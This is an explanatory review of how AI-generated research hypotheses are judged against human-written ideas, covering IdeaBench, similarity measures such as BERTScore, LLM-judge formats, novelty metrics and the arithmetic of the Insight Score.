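# Judging AI-generated scientific hypotheses by comparison with human-written ideas

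## What is being judged, and the ways to judge it

A research idea, or hypothesis, is a short proposal of what might be true or worth trying, written before anyone has done the work. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write any number of these proposals very cheaply, but judging them has not become as cheap. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify judging as the central bottleneck, because somebody has to pick out the good ideas before a laboratory spends money on the bad ones. A common method is to compare the model's idea with a human researcher's. A judge, sometimes an expert but more often a second language model, decides which is more original, more practical, or better in some other respect.

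### How a model gets its assignment

A model starts from a written instruction, called a prompt, which can be very open. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose users enter a research goal in plain language. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave their model one of seven topics in language-processing research, such as factuality or coding, and a template to fill in with a title, problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan.

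The following sections use a narrower example, *IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the references cited by a real paper. Its dataset contains 2,374 biomedical papers published in 2024, called target papers, and the 29,408 references they cite. Target papers needed at least one citation if they came from a top-ranked biomedical venue, and at least 20 if they came from elsewhere. The median target paper has ten references in the dataset, with a range of 3 to 62. The conference version of *IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2025) describes the same number of papers as covering eight research domains.

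The prompt for each target paper assigns the model the role of a biomedical researcher and contains the abstracts of the paper's references, but not the paper itself, with an instruction to write a novel hypothesis in one brief paragraph. The model writes three ideas per query. Guo and colleagues ran every model in two settings, "high resource" with all the references and "low resource" with only five. They drew the five from a pool that excluded reviews, books, papers with fewer than five citations, and anything the target paper did not cite in its background section. All seven models in the main test had training data that ended before 2024, so that none could recall the published answer. This precaution helps but is imperfect, because a paper that a journal published in 2024 may have circulated as a preprint well before.

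The human-written abstracts also need preparation, because they report results and a judge could recognise one at once among three speculative paragraphs. Guo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each target abstract as a proposal for research not yet done, without detailed results or specific figures. The rewritten version, called the target idea, is a human idea in GPT-4o's words.

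Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, use a similar design on a larger scale, with 11,683 human ideas from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. Their models receive the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that seem to have led up to the paper behind each human idea. They restrict the models this way because, if a model may write about anything, its ideas may differ from a researcher's only because it chose a different topic. Starting from the same earlier works removes most of that difference in topic, and the same reasoning applies to IdeaBench.

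The amount of text given to the judge varies considerably. IdeaBench uses one paragraph per idea. Xin and colleagues define an idea as five fields, namely title, research question, motivation, approach and experiment plan. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, use only the research question, because judging a full idea often means judging its method, feasibility and empirical promise together. The amount of text matters most for judging practical qualities, since a single paragraph gives little indication of whether the experiment could be run at all.

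### Why the answer is hard to mark

Unlike a mathematics problem, a reading list has no single correct answer. One of the IdeaBench target papers found that female mice and women resist the hypnotic effect of inhaled anaesthetics, mainly because of sex hormones. Given that paper's references, GPT-4o proposed that sleep-promoting and wake-promoting cells in one small region of the brain determine how well a patient's thinking recovers after an operation. The two ideas address different questions, and both are reasonable to draw from the same literature. Guo and colleagues themselves note that the target paper's idea is not guaranteed to be the most novel one its references could have produced.

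Researchers who still want an answer key for which idea is better have to use a substitute. Xin and colleagues use three, each in a separate part of their test. The better idea is the one whose paper a conference accepted, the one whose paper collected at least twice as many citations over a comparable time, or the one that two experts chose. Conference reviewers graded a finished paper, including its results, and citations depend on much besides the idea. The experts did judge the ideas themselves, but their part of the test has only 100 items, all of them pairs. The other two parts have 2,956 items in total, some of them pairs and some of them sets of four ideas to put in order.

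Experts are scarce, and paying them is expensive. Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers, paid 49 of them $300 each to write an idea (with $1,000 more for each of the five best), and paid $25 for each of 298 reviews. These payments total $27,150 for a study with three groups of 49 ideas. IdeaBench has just under 100,000 ideas, with three for each of 2,374 papers from each of seven models in each of two settings. Two expert reviews per idea at the same rate would cost about five million dollars, if enough reviewers could be found. Si and colleagues also warn that criteria for ideas are highly subjective and that even the best experts find quality hard to judge.

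The remaining way to judge an idea is to try it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each researcher had three months and spent 103 hours on average. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each idea cost about $2,660 to test. The projects were about prompting language models, a field the team chose partly because it needs very little hardware. Testing a hypothesis about anaesthesia requires animals or patients, and usually takes far more than three months.

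### What an evaluation has to decide

Anyone who sets up an evaluation has to decide what to compare the idea with, if anything. It can be judged alone, against a published idea, as in IdeaBench, or against other generated ideas, as in Co-Scientist, where hypotheses compete with each other. It can also be compared with ideas that people write for the evaluation. Si and colleagues paid experts to write ideas within ten days, and Gottweis and colleagues asked biomedical researchers for their "best guess" at 15 research goals. Published ideas are a stronger comparison than ideas written for a study because they have already survived their authors' doubts, a round of experiments and peer review.

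The judge can be an LLM, prompted to score, compare or rank texts, or a person. In IdeaBench the judge is GPT-4o, which is also one of the seven contestants. Human judges can be outside experts, as with Si and colleagues, or the people who posed the problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a survey of the second kind. In it, 26 models generated hypotheses from the context and research puzzles of real papers, and the scientist who wrote each paper received five of the hypotheses for it. Hardly anyone knows the puzzle better, but that scientist has also published a rival hypothesis.

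The evaluator must also name the quality in question and choose a format for the judge's answer.

### Scoring one, choosing between two, ordering a list

An invented example shows the formats. A model has written idea A, which is that people with diabetes lose a certain skin bacterium, that this slows the healing of foot ulcers, and that a cream restoring the bacterium will close the ulcers sooner. The published idea from the same reading list, B, is that high blood sugar keeps immune cells in the wound inflamed. The model has also written C, a sock that predicts ulcers from skin temperature, and D, a drug against an enzyme that breaks down collagen.

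In pointwise judging, the judge sees A alone and scores it on a scale, for example 7 out of 10 for novelty. One current prompt, printed in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), instructs the model to act as an "extremely demanding scientific reviewer" and score validity, feasibility, significance and clarity from 1 to 10. A separate prompt scores novelty from 1 to 5 against related work. Each idea needs only one judgment per prompt, and new ideas can be added at any time. However, unless the scores are defined, each judge decides what a 7 means. Si and colleagues defined the scores on their reviewers' form. A 5 for novelty means that the idea differs from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, a 6 means that it probably differs enough, and an 8 means that it differs in major ways from everything known.

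In pairwise judging, the judge sees two ideas and picks, for example, the more novel one, without rating either on a scale or having to say how much they differ. Comparing every pair among *n* ideas takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is six for four ideas and 4,950 for a hundred, so systems with many candidates hold tournaments that compare only some of the pairs. The judgments can also be inconsistent, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

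In listwise judging, the judge sees all four ideas in one prompt and ranks them, perhaps as C, A, B, D. IdeaBench uses this format. GPT-4o ranks the target idea together with the three generated ones and gives a brief reason for each place, without being told which idea is the published one. The benchmark's Insight Score is the average share of generated ideas that rank above the target idea. A single ranking orders all six pairs and cannot be circular. But the judge has to weigh several dense paragraphs at once, and A's second place depends on the other ideas in the list, so A might come last in a different one.

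Scores can always be sorted into a ranking, and Xin and colleagues use this to test pointwise and comparative judges on the same material, checking only whether each judge ranks the ideas correctly. A ranking cannot be converted into scores, however, because it does not show whether the top idea is good or only the best of four poor ones.

### Novelty and feasibility

Evaluators ask most about novelty, which is how far an idea departs from what is known, and feasibility, which is how likely it is that someone can carry the idea out with the means available. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) treat feasibility as part of an idea's value. They explain that ideas need both novelty and value, because a novel idea with no value is arbitrary and a valuable one is redundant if it isn't new.

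A proposal can easily be novel without being feasible, or the reverse. Probably nobody has suggested replacing all the skin bacteria of ten thousand newborns and following the children for seventy years to see who develops diabetic ulcers, but no ethics board would allow the study. Any diabetes clinic could test whether ulcers heal better when patients keep their weight off the foot, but clinics already prescribe that.

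Both words need more precise definitions than they usually get. Novelty depends on a date and on what the judge has read, so Si and colleagues told reviewers to count every paper online before July 2024 as existing work. It also depends on taste. Guo and colleagues imagine two users of their benchmark, Bob and Alice. For Bob, novelty means new methods or instruments that open up questions nobody could study before, while for Alice it can mean applying existing knowledge to a new problem. Alice would find Idea A, a known kind of cream for a new purpose, more novel than Bob would. The IdeaBench prompt has a slot for the quality being judged, which can hold either definition or just the word "novelty".

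Feasibility depends on the resources of whoever would carry out the idea. Si and colleagues specify a typical computer-science doctoral student with one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models and few graphics processors. They separate feasibility from expected effectiveness, the chance that the idea will turn out to work. The two can differ, since a clinic could test the cream in A quite easily and find that it does nothing. When a generated idea is compared with a published one, judgments of feasibility favour the published idea because somebody has already carried it out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers have verified the target idea but not the generated ones.

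### Where the judgments go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of these judgments. They show developers whether one model proposes better ideas than another. IdeaBench, for example, scores each model on each quality being judged. If the judge errs, the benchmark ranks the models in the wrong order.

Systems that generate ideas also use this kind of judgment as a filter, where mistakes are harder to notice because a good idea that loses may never reach a scientist. The agent that Si and colleagues built writes 4,000 short ideas on a topic, discards near-duplicates, which leaves about 5%, and expands the rest into full proposals. An LLM judge then compares the proposals in pairs to decide which rank highest. Co-Scientist also has a ranking agent that compares hypotheses, and the research team tested some of the system's biomedical proposals in the laboratory.

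Comparisons also support the broadest claim in the field, that models' ideas match or surpass those of human experts. That claim requires a fair comparison, and Si and colleagues took unusual care to make theirs fair. They matched the topics of human and AI proposals one for one, used a language model to edit all proposals into the same style, and did not tell reviewers whether a person or a model had written each one. The first author then read every edited human proposal to check that the editing had preserved its content.

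## Scoring an idea by its similarity to a published one

If a published paper contains a good idea, the easiest way to score a generated idea is to measure its semantic similarity to the published one, or how close the two texts are in meaning. This doesn't require an expert. Guo and colleagues report two such measures in IdeaBench, partly to show what their own ranking method adds.

### Three measures of closeness

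The simplest measure compares whole texts. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that work like coordinates, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. For example, the two-coordinate embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, use the formula to check how much a model repeats itself, by averaging 1 minus the similarity over every pair of its ideas. The same formula can compare a generated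 idea with a published one, but each embedding represents a whole paragraph, mixing its topic, claim and method.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare texts in smaller pieces. Their program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a language model such as BERT gives each token its own embedding. The embedding depends on the rest of the sentence, so "culture" gets different numbers in a sentence about bacteria and in one about opera. The program then matches each token *xᵢ* of the published text *x* with the most similar token *yⱼ* of the generated text *y*. The average of these best similarities is the recall, *R*. Precision, *P*, starts from the generated text instead, and *F*₁ combines the two:

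*R* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

*P* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the published text has three tokens whose best matches in the generated text score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the generated text has two tokens whose best matches in the published text score 0.9 and 0.8. Recall is only 0.70 because the generated text has no close match for the third published token. Precision is 0.85, and *F*₁ is about 0.77. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

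Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to evaluate machine translations and image captions. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", older measures that rely on shared words score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares meanings instead, and on outputs from 363 systems its scores matched human ratings better than the older measures did. But a hypothesis, unlike a translation, can be good without meaning the same as the reference.

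The third measure uses an LLM judge instead of arithmetic. In IdeaBench, GPT-4o compares a generated hypothesis with the target paper's abstract, rates their overlap from 1 (little or none) to 10 (a perfect or nearly perfect match), and explains the rating in one sentence. A model writes three ideas for each paper, and GPT-4o rates only the one with the highest BERTScore.

### Two variants

Kumar and colleagues take their human ideas from the passages where a paper's authors suggest future research. They delete those passages, give a model the rest of the paper and ask it for ideas. A matching program then scores the extent to which each generated idea appears among the authors' own. The Idea Alignment Score adds up these scores for a paper, divides by the number of ideas the authors proposed, and averages the result over all papers in a field. Kumar and colleagues divide by this number because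 they want a model to find at least the authors' ideas, and extra ones may or may not be useful.

To choose the matching program, they collected 61 pairs of ideas that matched and 61 that did not. A model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another was 65.5% accurate, BERTScore was 75.4% accurate, and a prompted GPT-3.5 was 91.8% accurate. Guessing would get 50%, so BERTScore was only about halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, even though deciding whether two ideas match is much easier than deciding whether an idea is good.

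*AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores an idea's motivation and its experiment plan separately. It pairs each of 3,495 AI conference papers with five earlier works that inspired it. Four idea-generating systems, all using GPT-4o, produced ideas from those earlier works. DeepSeek V3 then graded from 0 to 5 how well each idea matched the target paper's topic and how well it matched the paper's idea. Every system scored at least 4.97 on topic, as expected, since the systems received the topic as input. A similarity measure that mostly picked up topic would therefore have rated them all as nearly perfect. On the idea itself, they scored only 2.4 to 3.6 for motivation and 2.0 to 2.7 for the experiment plan.

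Qiu and colleagues also asked the judge which of four ideas a generated idea most resembled. The four were the target idea and three decoys, two of which came from the works that had inspired the target. A system succeeded on a paper if the judge picked the target for at least one of the system's two ideas. The success rate was 51% to 61% for motivations but 38% to 46% for plans. Random picks would give a success rate of about 44% (1 − 0.75²), so there is little sign that the plans were closer to the target than to the decoys.

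### What IdeaBench found in 2024

IdeaBench tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. They are now long out of date, so their similarity scores are mainly useful as a test of the measures. Each model received either five references or all of them, for 14 settings in all. For each setting, Guo and colleagues report the 80th percentile score, which a fifth of the ideas exceeded. For BERTScore, it ranged only from 0.565 to 0.620 across the settings.

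Guo and colleagues compared the target abstracts with GPT-4o's paraphrases of them and found an average BERTScore of 0.718, which they treat as the practical ceiling instead of 1. They report no corresponding floor, such as the score of a hypothesis paired with an unrelated abstract, so it is hard to tell how good a score of 0.6 is. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that raw scores bunch together. To correct for this, they average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, then convert each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves the ranking of systems unchanged.

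The ranking is odd in any case. With all the references, GPT-4o Mini had the highest BERTScore, 0.620, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, came second at 0.619. GPT-4o scored 0.608. The largest Llama model scored lowest, when given five references. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have stayed closer to its sources and so produced ideas that really were nearer the published ones. But choosing a research assistant by BERTScore would mean preferring it to GPT-4o, and few people who had used both would do that.

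GPT-4o's overlap ratings were even coarser: eight of the 14 settings scored 8, and the rest scored 6 or 7. But the ratings responded more strongly than BERTScore did to a change that ought to matter. For papers with at least 15 references, when Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini the full list instead of one reference, the overlap rating rose from 2.6 to 6.3, while BERTScore rose from 0.567 to 0.594.

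The ratings failed badly on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that Guo and colleagues left out of their main results because so much of its text was irrelevant or incoherent. One of its answers contains a hypothesis about microplastics followed by thanks to the user, a letter-style sign-off and advice on reformatting the prompt. The model still got an overlap rating of 8 in both settings, as high as any model in the main test.

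### The argument against similarity

Guo and colleagues object that similarity alone may miss qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Their objection is brief, but four premises support it.

*The same background supports many good ideas.* The two anaesthesia hypotheses in the previous section came from the same reading list but had different subjects. Researchers in the same field also rarely have the same idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared each 2026 paper on machine learning systems with the five most similar other papers from that year. Only 28% of the papers shared a problem with any of the five, and only 4% shared an approach. We should therefore expect most good ideas to score low when compared with a single published idea.

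*An idea that is better than the published one loses marks.* A copy of the published idea gets the highest possible score, so an improvement lowers the score just as a mistake would.

Two texts can share a topic and make opposite claims. One target idea in IdeaBench is that urban vegetation does little against air pollution and may even worsen it at street level, so research should concentrate on cutting emissions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the same paper's references, generated the idea that green spaces with native trees may filter fine particles and nitrogen dioxide from the air, which would be especially important where traffic is dense. The generated idea is probably wrong if the published paper is right.

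The two texts make opposed claims, but most of the important words in one closely match words in the other, including "urban", "air" and "pollution". Only a few words express the disagreement, such as "limited" and "worsen" in one text and "mitigate" and "filter" in the other. Without its optional weighting, BERTScore gives each of these words no more weight in its average than any other token. Guo and colleagues use the pair to illustrate feasibility and give no similarity score for it, so we can only guess how high it would score. An LLM judge might well mention the contradiction in its explanation, but its rating would still combine the shared topic and the opposed claims into one number.

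*One changed detail can make an idea impossible to carry out.* The invented proposal for a cream that restores a skin bacterium could instead name a bacterium that nobody can grow in a laboratory. The two proposals would differ by a single name and score as near-duplicates, but nobody could make the second cream.

A more careful measure could detect the contradiction about trees and the impossible bacterium, because a close reading of the text reveals both. The more serious objection is that even a perfect measure of similarity would give a low score to a good idea that differed from the published one.

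### Distance as a measure of novelty

Distance from published ideas might still be a sign of novelty, even if closeness to one is a poor sign of quality. Qiu and colleagues built a novelty score, printed as (1 + distance from later papers) × citations / (1 + distance from earlier papers), where earlier papers are those from before October 2023 and the citations are those of the later papers. This score falls as an idea gets further from earlier work, when a novelty score should rise. Perhaps the "distances" are really similarities.

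A simpler score is the distance to the nearest earlier paper, but it rewards irrelevance. Given a reading list on foot ulcers, a proposal about frog mating calls would score as the most novel. Sinhahajari and colleagues found a related problem when generated research questions lay further from the background papers even though experts called them narrow.

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested such scores without needing to know how novel any paper was. They kept each paper fixed, changed the pool of papers that a metric compared it with, and checked whether the score changed as three axioms require. The score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content, rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper, and fall as the pool comes from later years. They sampled 100 papers from each of ten AI research tasks and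 tested ten systems, eight of them on all three axioms.

The table gives the percentage of papers for which each of four systems changed its score in the right direction. NovaScore breaks a paper into individual claims and checks each against the pool. The AI Scientist judge is an LLM that searches the literature and decides whether the work is novel. RAG-Novelty is an LLM that retrieves similar papers and then rates novelty. An unchanged score counts as a failure, so systems whose scores often stay the same can fall well below 50%.

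| Change to the pool | Distance to nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrase of it | 99 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims over other papers | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Swap the newest earlier papers for later ones | 42 | 31 | 40 | 17 |

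Distance is excellent at catching copies but much weaker when the paper's claims already exist in several different places. Liu and Zhai count its perfect result on the distant field as correct, which is reasonable because a paper on drug discovery is new to readers of computer-vision papers. But distance also gives an off-topic idea a high novelty score when the pool stays the same, so the metric needs a separate check that the idea is relevant. No system reliably scored a paper as less novel against later work, even though later work is the most likely to have absorbed its contribution.

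Liu and Zhai also tested the distance score on 197 real cases from conference reviews in which a reviewer named an earlier work that undermined a paper's novelty. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper was nearer. The named work was typically the eighth nearest. They estimate that averaging over the nearest twenty or so papers would include it in more than half the cases.

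A novelty metric can correlate with reviewers' novelty scores without measuring novelty, because those scores also reflect general quality. In Liu and Zhai's 200-paper samples of the highest- and lowest-rated conference papers, RAG-Novelty had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. The correlation barely changed when they replaced the metric's information about similar papers with information retrieved for a random other paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone. The metric seems to have been measuring general quality. The pairwise tournament that Si and colleagues use to rank proposals had a similar problem, since a paper dropped about as far when Liu and Zhai added an unrelated paper as when they added a copy.

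The best result came from OpenNovelty, an LLM system that writes an assessment and cites its evidence. On two of the tasks, it traced every exact copy and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims to the planted text, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. Liu and Zhai tested only AI papers. They also regard the axioms only as necessary conditions, so a system could pass every test and still judge novelty poorly.

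### What similarity can still test

Scoring a hypothesis by its similarity to a published idea tests whether a model can arrive at a discovery that somebody actually made. Given the references of one IdeaBench paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed that vitamin D alters gut bacteria, which in turn affect how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy. The paper had shown very nearly this in mice. That result is evidence for the hypothesis, whereas a judge can call a hypothesis exciting without any evidence that it is true. The test is somewhat easier than it looks, because researchers already know their result when they write the reference list, and the list hints at it.

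Fluent prose also does little to raise a BERTScore. A confident tone or a string of fashionable techniques raises the score only if the published text contains something similar, whereas a judge asked which idea is better may be influenced by the writing. GPT-4o's overlap rating is less protected from this influence because it depends on an LLM's impression of the text.

A close match is therefore evidence in an idea's favour, provided somebody has read both texts and ruled out a contradiction. Scientists also tend to like generated ideas that resemble their own. A poor match is much weaker evidence against an idea. Two 2026 benchmarks still judge generated ideas against human research, but they no longer require one generated idea to match one published idea as a whole.

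### Matching parts of ideas

Zhong and colleagues compared ideas part by part. They had six language models write a total of more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, and compared these with 11,566 human papers from 2026. A model summarised every paper and proposal in five slots (contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan). For each human paper, a search found the five most similar proposals, and an LLM judge assessed slot by slot whether any of them matched.

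Some slots are much easier to match than others, so Zhong and colleagues weight each slot by its rarity. The weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that slot. In machine learning systems, *p* is 28% for problems and 4% for approaches, which gives weights of about 1.8 and 4.6. Matching an approach therefore counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem. The final score is the weighted share of human slots that the proposals cover. Zhong and colleagues compare it with the score that human papers get when compared with each other, which is only 11% to 14%. The models reached on average 18% of that human level.

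The slots also show where proposals differ from papers. Some language models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and moving them in and out of fast memory takes time. One human paper deals with this by retraining the component that selects experts, so that it favours recently used ones. Two generated proposals address the same problem and share most of the paper's vocabulary, but only one matches its approach by retraining that component. The other leaves the model unchanged and predicts which experts to load in advance. The models that generated the proposals matched human problems and motivations far more often than approaches or plans.

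Zhong and colleagues tested whether a match indicates quality by having 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 36 to 47 for the other models and 49 for the human papers. Vague proposals may be easier to match. On expected success, however, proposals that matched no human paper trailed unmatched human papers by 26 points, while proposals with a match trailed their human counterparts by only 15. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so suspicion may have lowered some ratings.

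The slot judge is reasonably accurate. On 40 test pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches, but only 70% of the time on motivations. Zhong and colleagues accept that a high matching score does not by itself mean an idea is of high quality, and they present the score as a measure of how well models anticipate what a research community will choose to do.

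### Comparing whole populations

Chen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, drop the matching of individual ideas altogether. They ask whether a model's ideas, taken together, are of the same kinds as human ideas from the same earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini gives each idea one of seven labels for its motivation, such as a missing explanation or a shortage of evidence, and one of seven for its method. They then compare the share of ideas under each label using the total variation distance,

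TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

where *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of human and model ideas with label *c*. The result is the fraction of a model's ideas that would need a different label for the two distributions to agree.

For motivations, the distance ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Most of it comes from one label, the need to connect separate bodies of work, which motivates only 12.1% of human ideas but 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. The 52.1-point gap between 12.1% and 64.2% accounts for all of the largest distance. Methods show the same tendency, with 5.1% of human ideas mainly combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas.

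This comparison avoids the strongest objection to scoring by similarity, since no single idea is marked down for differing from a published one. It depends on the labels, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed well with two human annotators when assigning them (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods). Chen and colleagues add that combining existing work can be a good contribution. Their distances describe thousands of ideas as a group, so they cannot show which of two ideas is better.

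## Ranking the published idea among generated ones

The Insight Score in IdeaBench is a direct measure of whether generated ideas are better than the published one, which the distance between them doesn't show. Guo and colleagues base the score on GPT-4o's ranking of the published idea among the generated ones.

### From a ranking to a score

The ranking prompt lists the ideas without their origins, names the quality to rank by, and requires a numbered list with the best idea first, which leaves no room for ties. If a model generated *n* ideas for a paper, the target idea's rank, *r*, is therefore a whole number from 1 to *n* + 1. The Insight Score is an average over all *m* target papers:

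Insight Score = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − 1)/*n*

A target idea in first place contributes 0 and one in last place contributes 1, so a higher score is better for the model.

In the invented example about foot ulcers, the judge ranked the ideas C, A, B, D. The published idea, B, came third, so this paper contributes (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3. Suppose the same model also wrote three ideas for each of three other papers, whose published ideas ranked first, second and fourth. Those papers contribute 0, 1/3 and 1. The Insight Score is the average of the four contributions, 2/4, or 0.5.

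Four ideas can be ordered in 24 ways, but the score depends only on the target idea's place, so swapping C and A would not change it. The average also doesn't show how consistent a model is across papers. Target ranks of 1, 1, 4 and 4 would again give 0.5, even though all of the model's ideas lose to the target on two papers and beat it on the other two.

### What the formula implies

Guo and colleagues explain what scores of 0 and 1 mean and treat 0.5 as the dividing line, but they don't spell out why. Because each list contains only one target idea, the *r* − 1 ideas ranked above it are all generated. Dividing that number by *n* gives the share of a paper's generated ideas that rank above the target, and the Insight Score is the average of that share across papers. For example, GPT-4o's highest novelty score was 0.766. With three ideas for each of 2,374 papers, about 5,455 of its 7,122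 ideas ranked above the published idea they were compared with, and the average published idea ranked 3.3 out of 4.

A judge that ordered the ideas at random would be equally likely to put the target in any of the *n* + 1 places. The target's average rank would be (*n* + 2)/2, and the average score would be (*n*/2)/*n*, which is 0.5 for any *n*. For some other scores computed from the same ranking, the value expected from random ordering depends on *n*. For example, the chance that at least one generated idea beats the target in a random order is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75% for three generated ideas and 91% for ten.

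The same argument works for a judge that does not rank at random. If each generated idea has the same chance *p* of beating the target, then on average *np* of the *n* ideas rank above it, and dividing by *n* gives an expected score of *p*. This holds even if the outcomes for different ideas are not independent. Generating more ideas makes the estimate more precise but does not change the expected score.

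The gain in precision is limited. Under random ordering, the standard deviation of one paper's score is

√((*n* + 2)/(12*n*))

If the ideas are ordered at random, the standard deviation of a single paper's score is 0.50 with one generated idea, 0.37 with three and 0.32 with ten, and it never falls below 0.29. All the generated ideas for a paper are compared with the same published idea, so they all benefit if it is unusually weak. Adding papers is more effective because quadrupling their number halves the error in the average score. With 2,374 papers and three generated ideas each, random ordering would give an average score within about 0.015 of 0.5 in 19 cases out of 20.

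### The warning about the number of ideas

Guo and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only if every model generates the same number of ideas. They had GPT-4o Mini write lists of different lengths and found that the target idea ranked lower on average in longer lists. That alone is no reason for concern, because a constant *p* gives an average rank of 1 + *np*, which also grows with *n*, and the formula divides by *n* to correct for this.

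In their example, a model that writes three ideas for a paper scores 0.667 if the target ranks third, and the same model scores 4/10, or 0.4, if it writes ten and the target ranks fifth. The fifth place comes from their experiment, but they assumed the third place. A model with a *p* of 0.4 would put the target at an average rank of 2.2 in the shorter list, and a model with a *p* of 0.667 would put it at 7.7 in the longer one. The example therefore assumes the difference in scores that it is supposed to demonstrate.

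The number of ideas may still have a real effect on the score. In the main results, GPT-4o Mini had a novelty score of 0.528 with three ideas and all the references, which puts the target's average rank at about 2.6. If the fifth place in the longer list refers to novelty, the score fell from about 0.53 to 0.4. This comparison is rough because the longer lists came only from papers with at least 15 references. A drop would not be surprising, though, since a model may run out of good ideas before the tenth, and a judge may handle eleven paragraphs differently from four. Holding *n* fixed is a sensible precaution against both, even though the arithmetic does not require it.

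Their other reason is that short lists produce coarse scores. With six generated ideas, dropping the target from fourth place to fifth raises the score from 0.5 to 0.667. With ten, dropping it from sixth to seventh raises the score from 0.5 to only 0.6. This coarseness matters for a single paper, but across 2,374 papers, a change of one place in one list of four changes the average by only 0.00014.

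### The published idea in GPT-4o's words

The ranking depends on how GPT-4o presents the published idea. Under the rewriting prompt, GPT-4o must write a concise paragraph "as if you are proposing your own research idea or hypothesis", beginning with "Hypothesis:" or "Given that". It must leave out detailed results but include a high-level summary of the findings, even though a proposal for research not yet done would have no findings.

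Several of the target ideas they print still read like reports. One, about scheduling home health visits, includes the result that the proposed algorithm outperformed established ones in comparative experiments. A second describes the release of version 1.7 of CADD, a tool that scores genetic variants, and its better performance on several datasets. A third gives the result of a phase III lung cancer trial, in which adding the drug nivolumab to chemotherapy did not significantly delay the disease's progression.

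The generated ideas did not go through this rewriting, and some of them contain clues to their origin. GPT-4o's rival to the CADD paper lists the insights it combines and cites them as "Abstracts 5, 6, 26". Its rival to the scheduling paper opens with a reference to a "novel hypothesis". The generation prompt included a request for a novel hypothesis, but the word "novel" does not appear in the rewriting prompt. A judge ranking by novelty might place an idea higher because it is described as novel, and Guo and colleagues do not report testing for this. They could have reduced the problem by having one model rewrite all four ideas in the same way, much as Si and colleagues did with their human and AI proposals. The printed template also always puts the target idea first, which could bias the ranking if a judge favours certain positions.

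The choice of papers also affects the comparison. GPT-4o ranked the CADD update last for novelty, calling it an incremental improvement to an existing tool. That seems fair, but a hypothesis doesn't have to be very original to rank above a software update. For papers as recent as 2024, the 20-citation threshold outside the top venues probably favours widely used tools and large trials, whose value often has little to do with novelty.

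The reasons GPT-4o gave for its feasibility rankings are harder to defend. It ranked the lung cancer trial last because the benefits were modest and the side effects more frequent. But doctors had already run the trial, so it was feasible. GPT-4o seems to have judged how promising the treatment was, which is closer to expected effectiveness than to feasibility.

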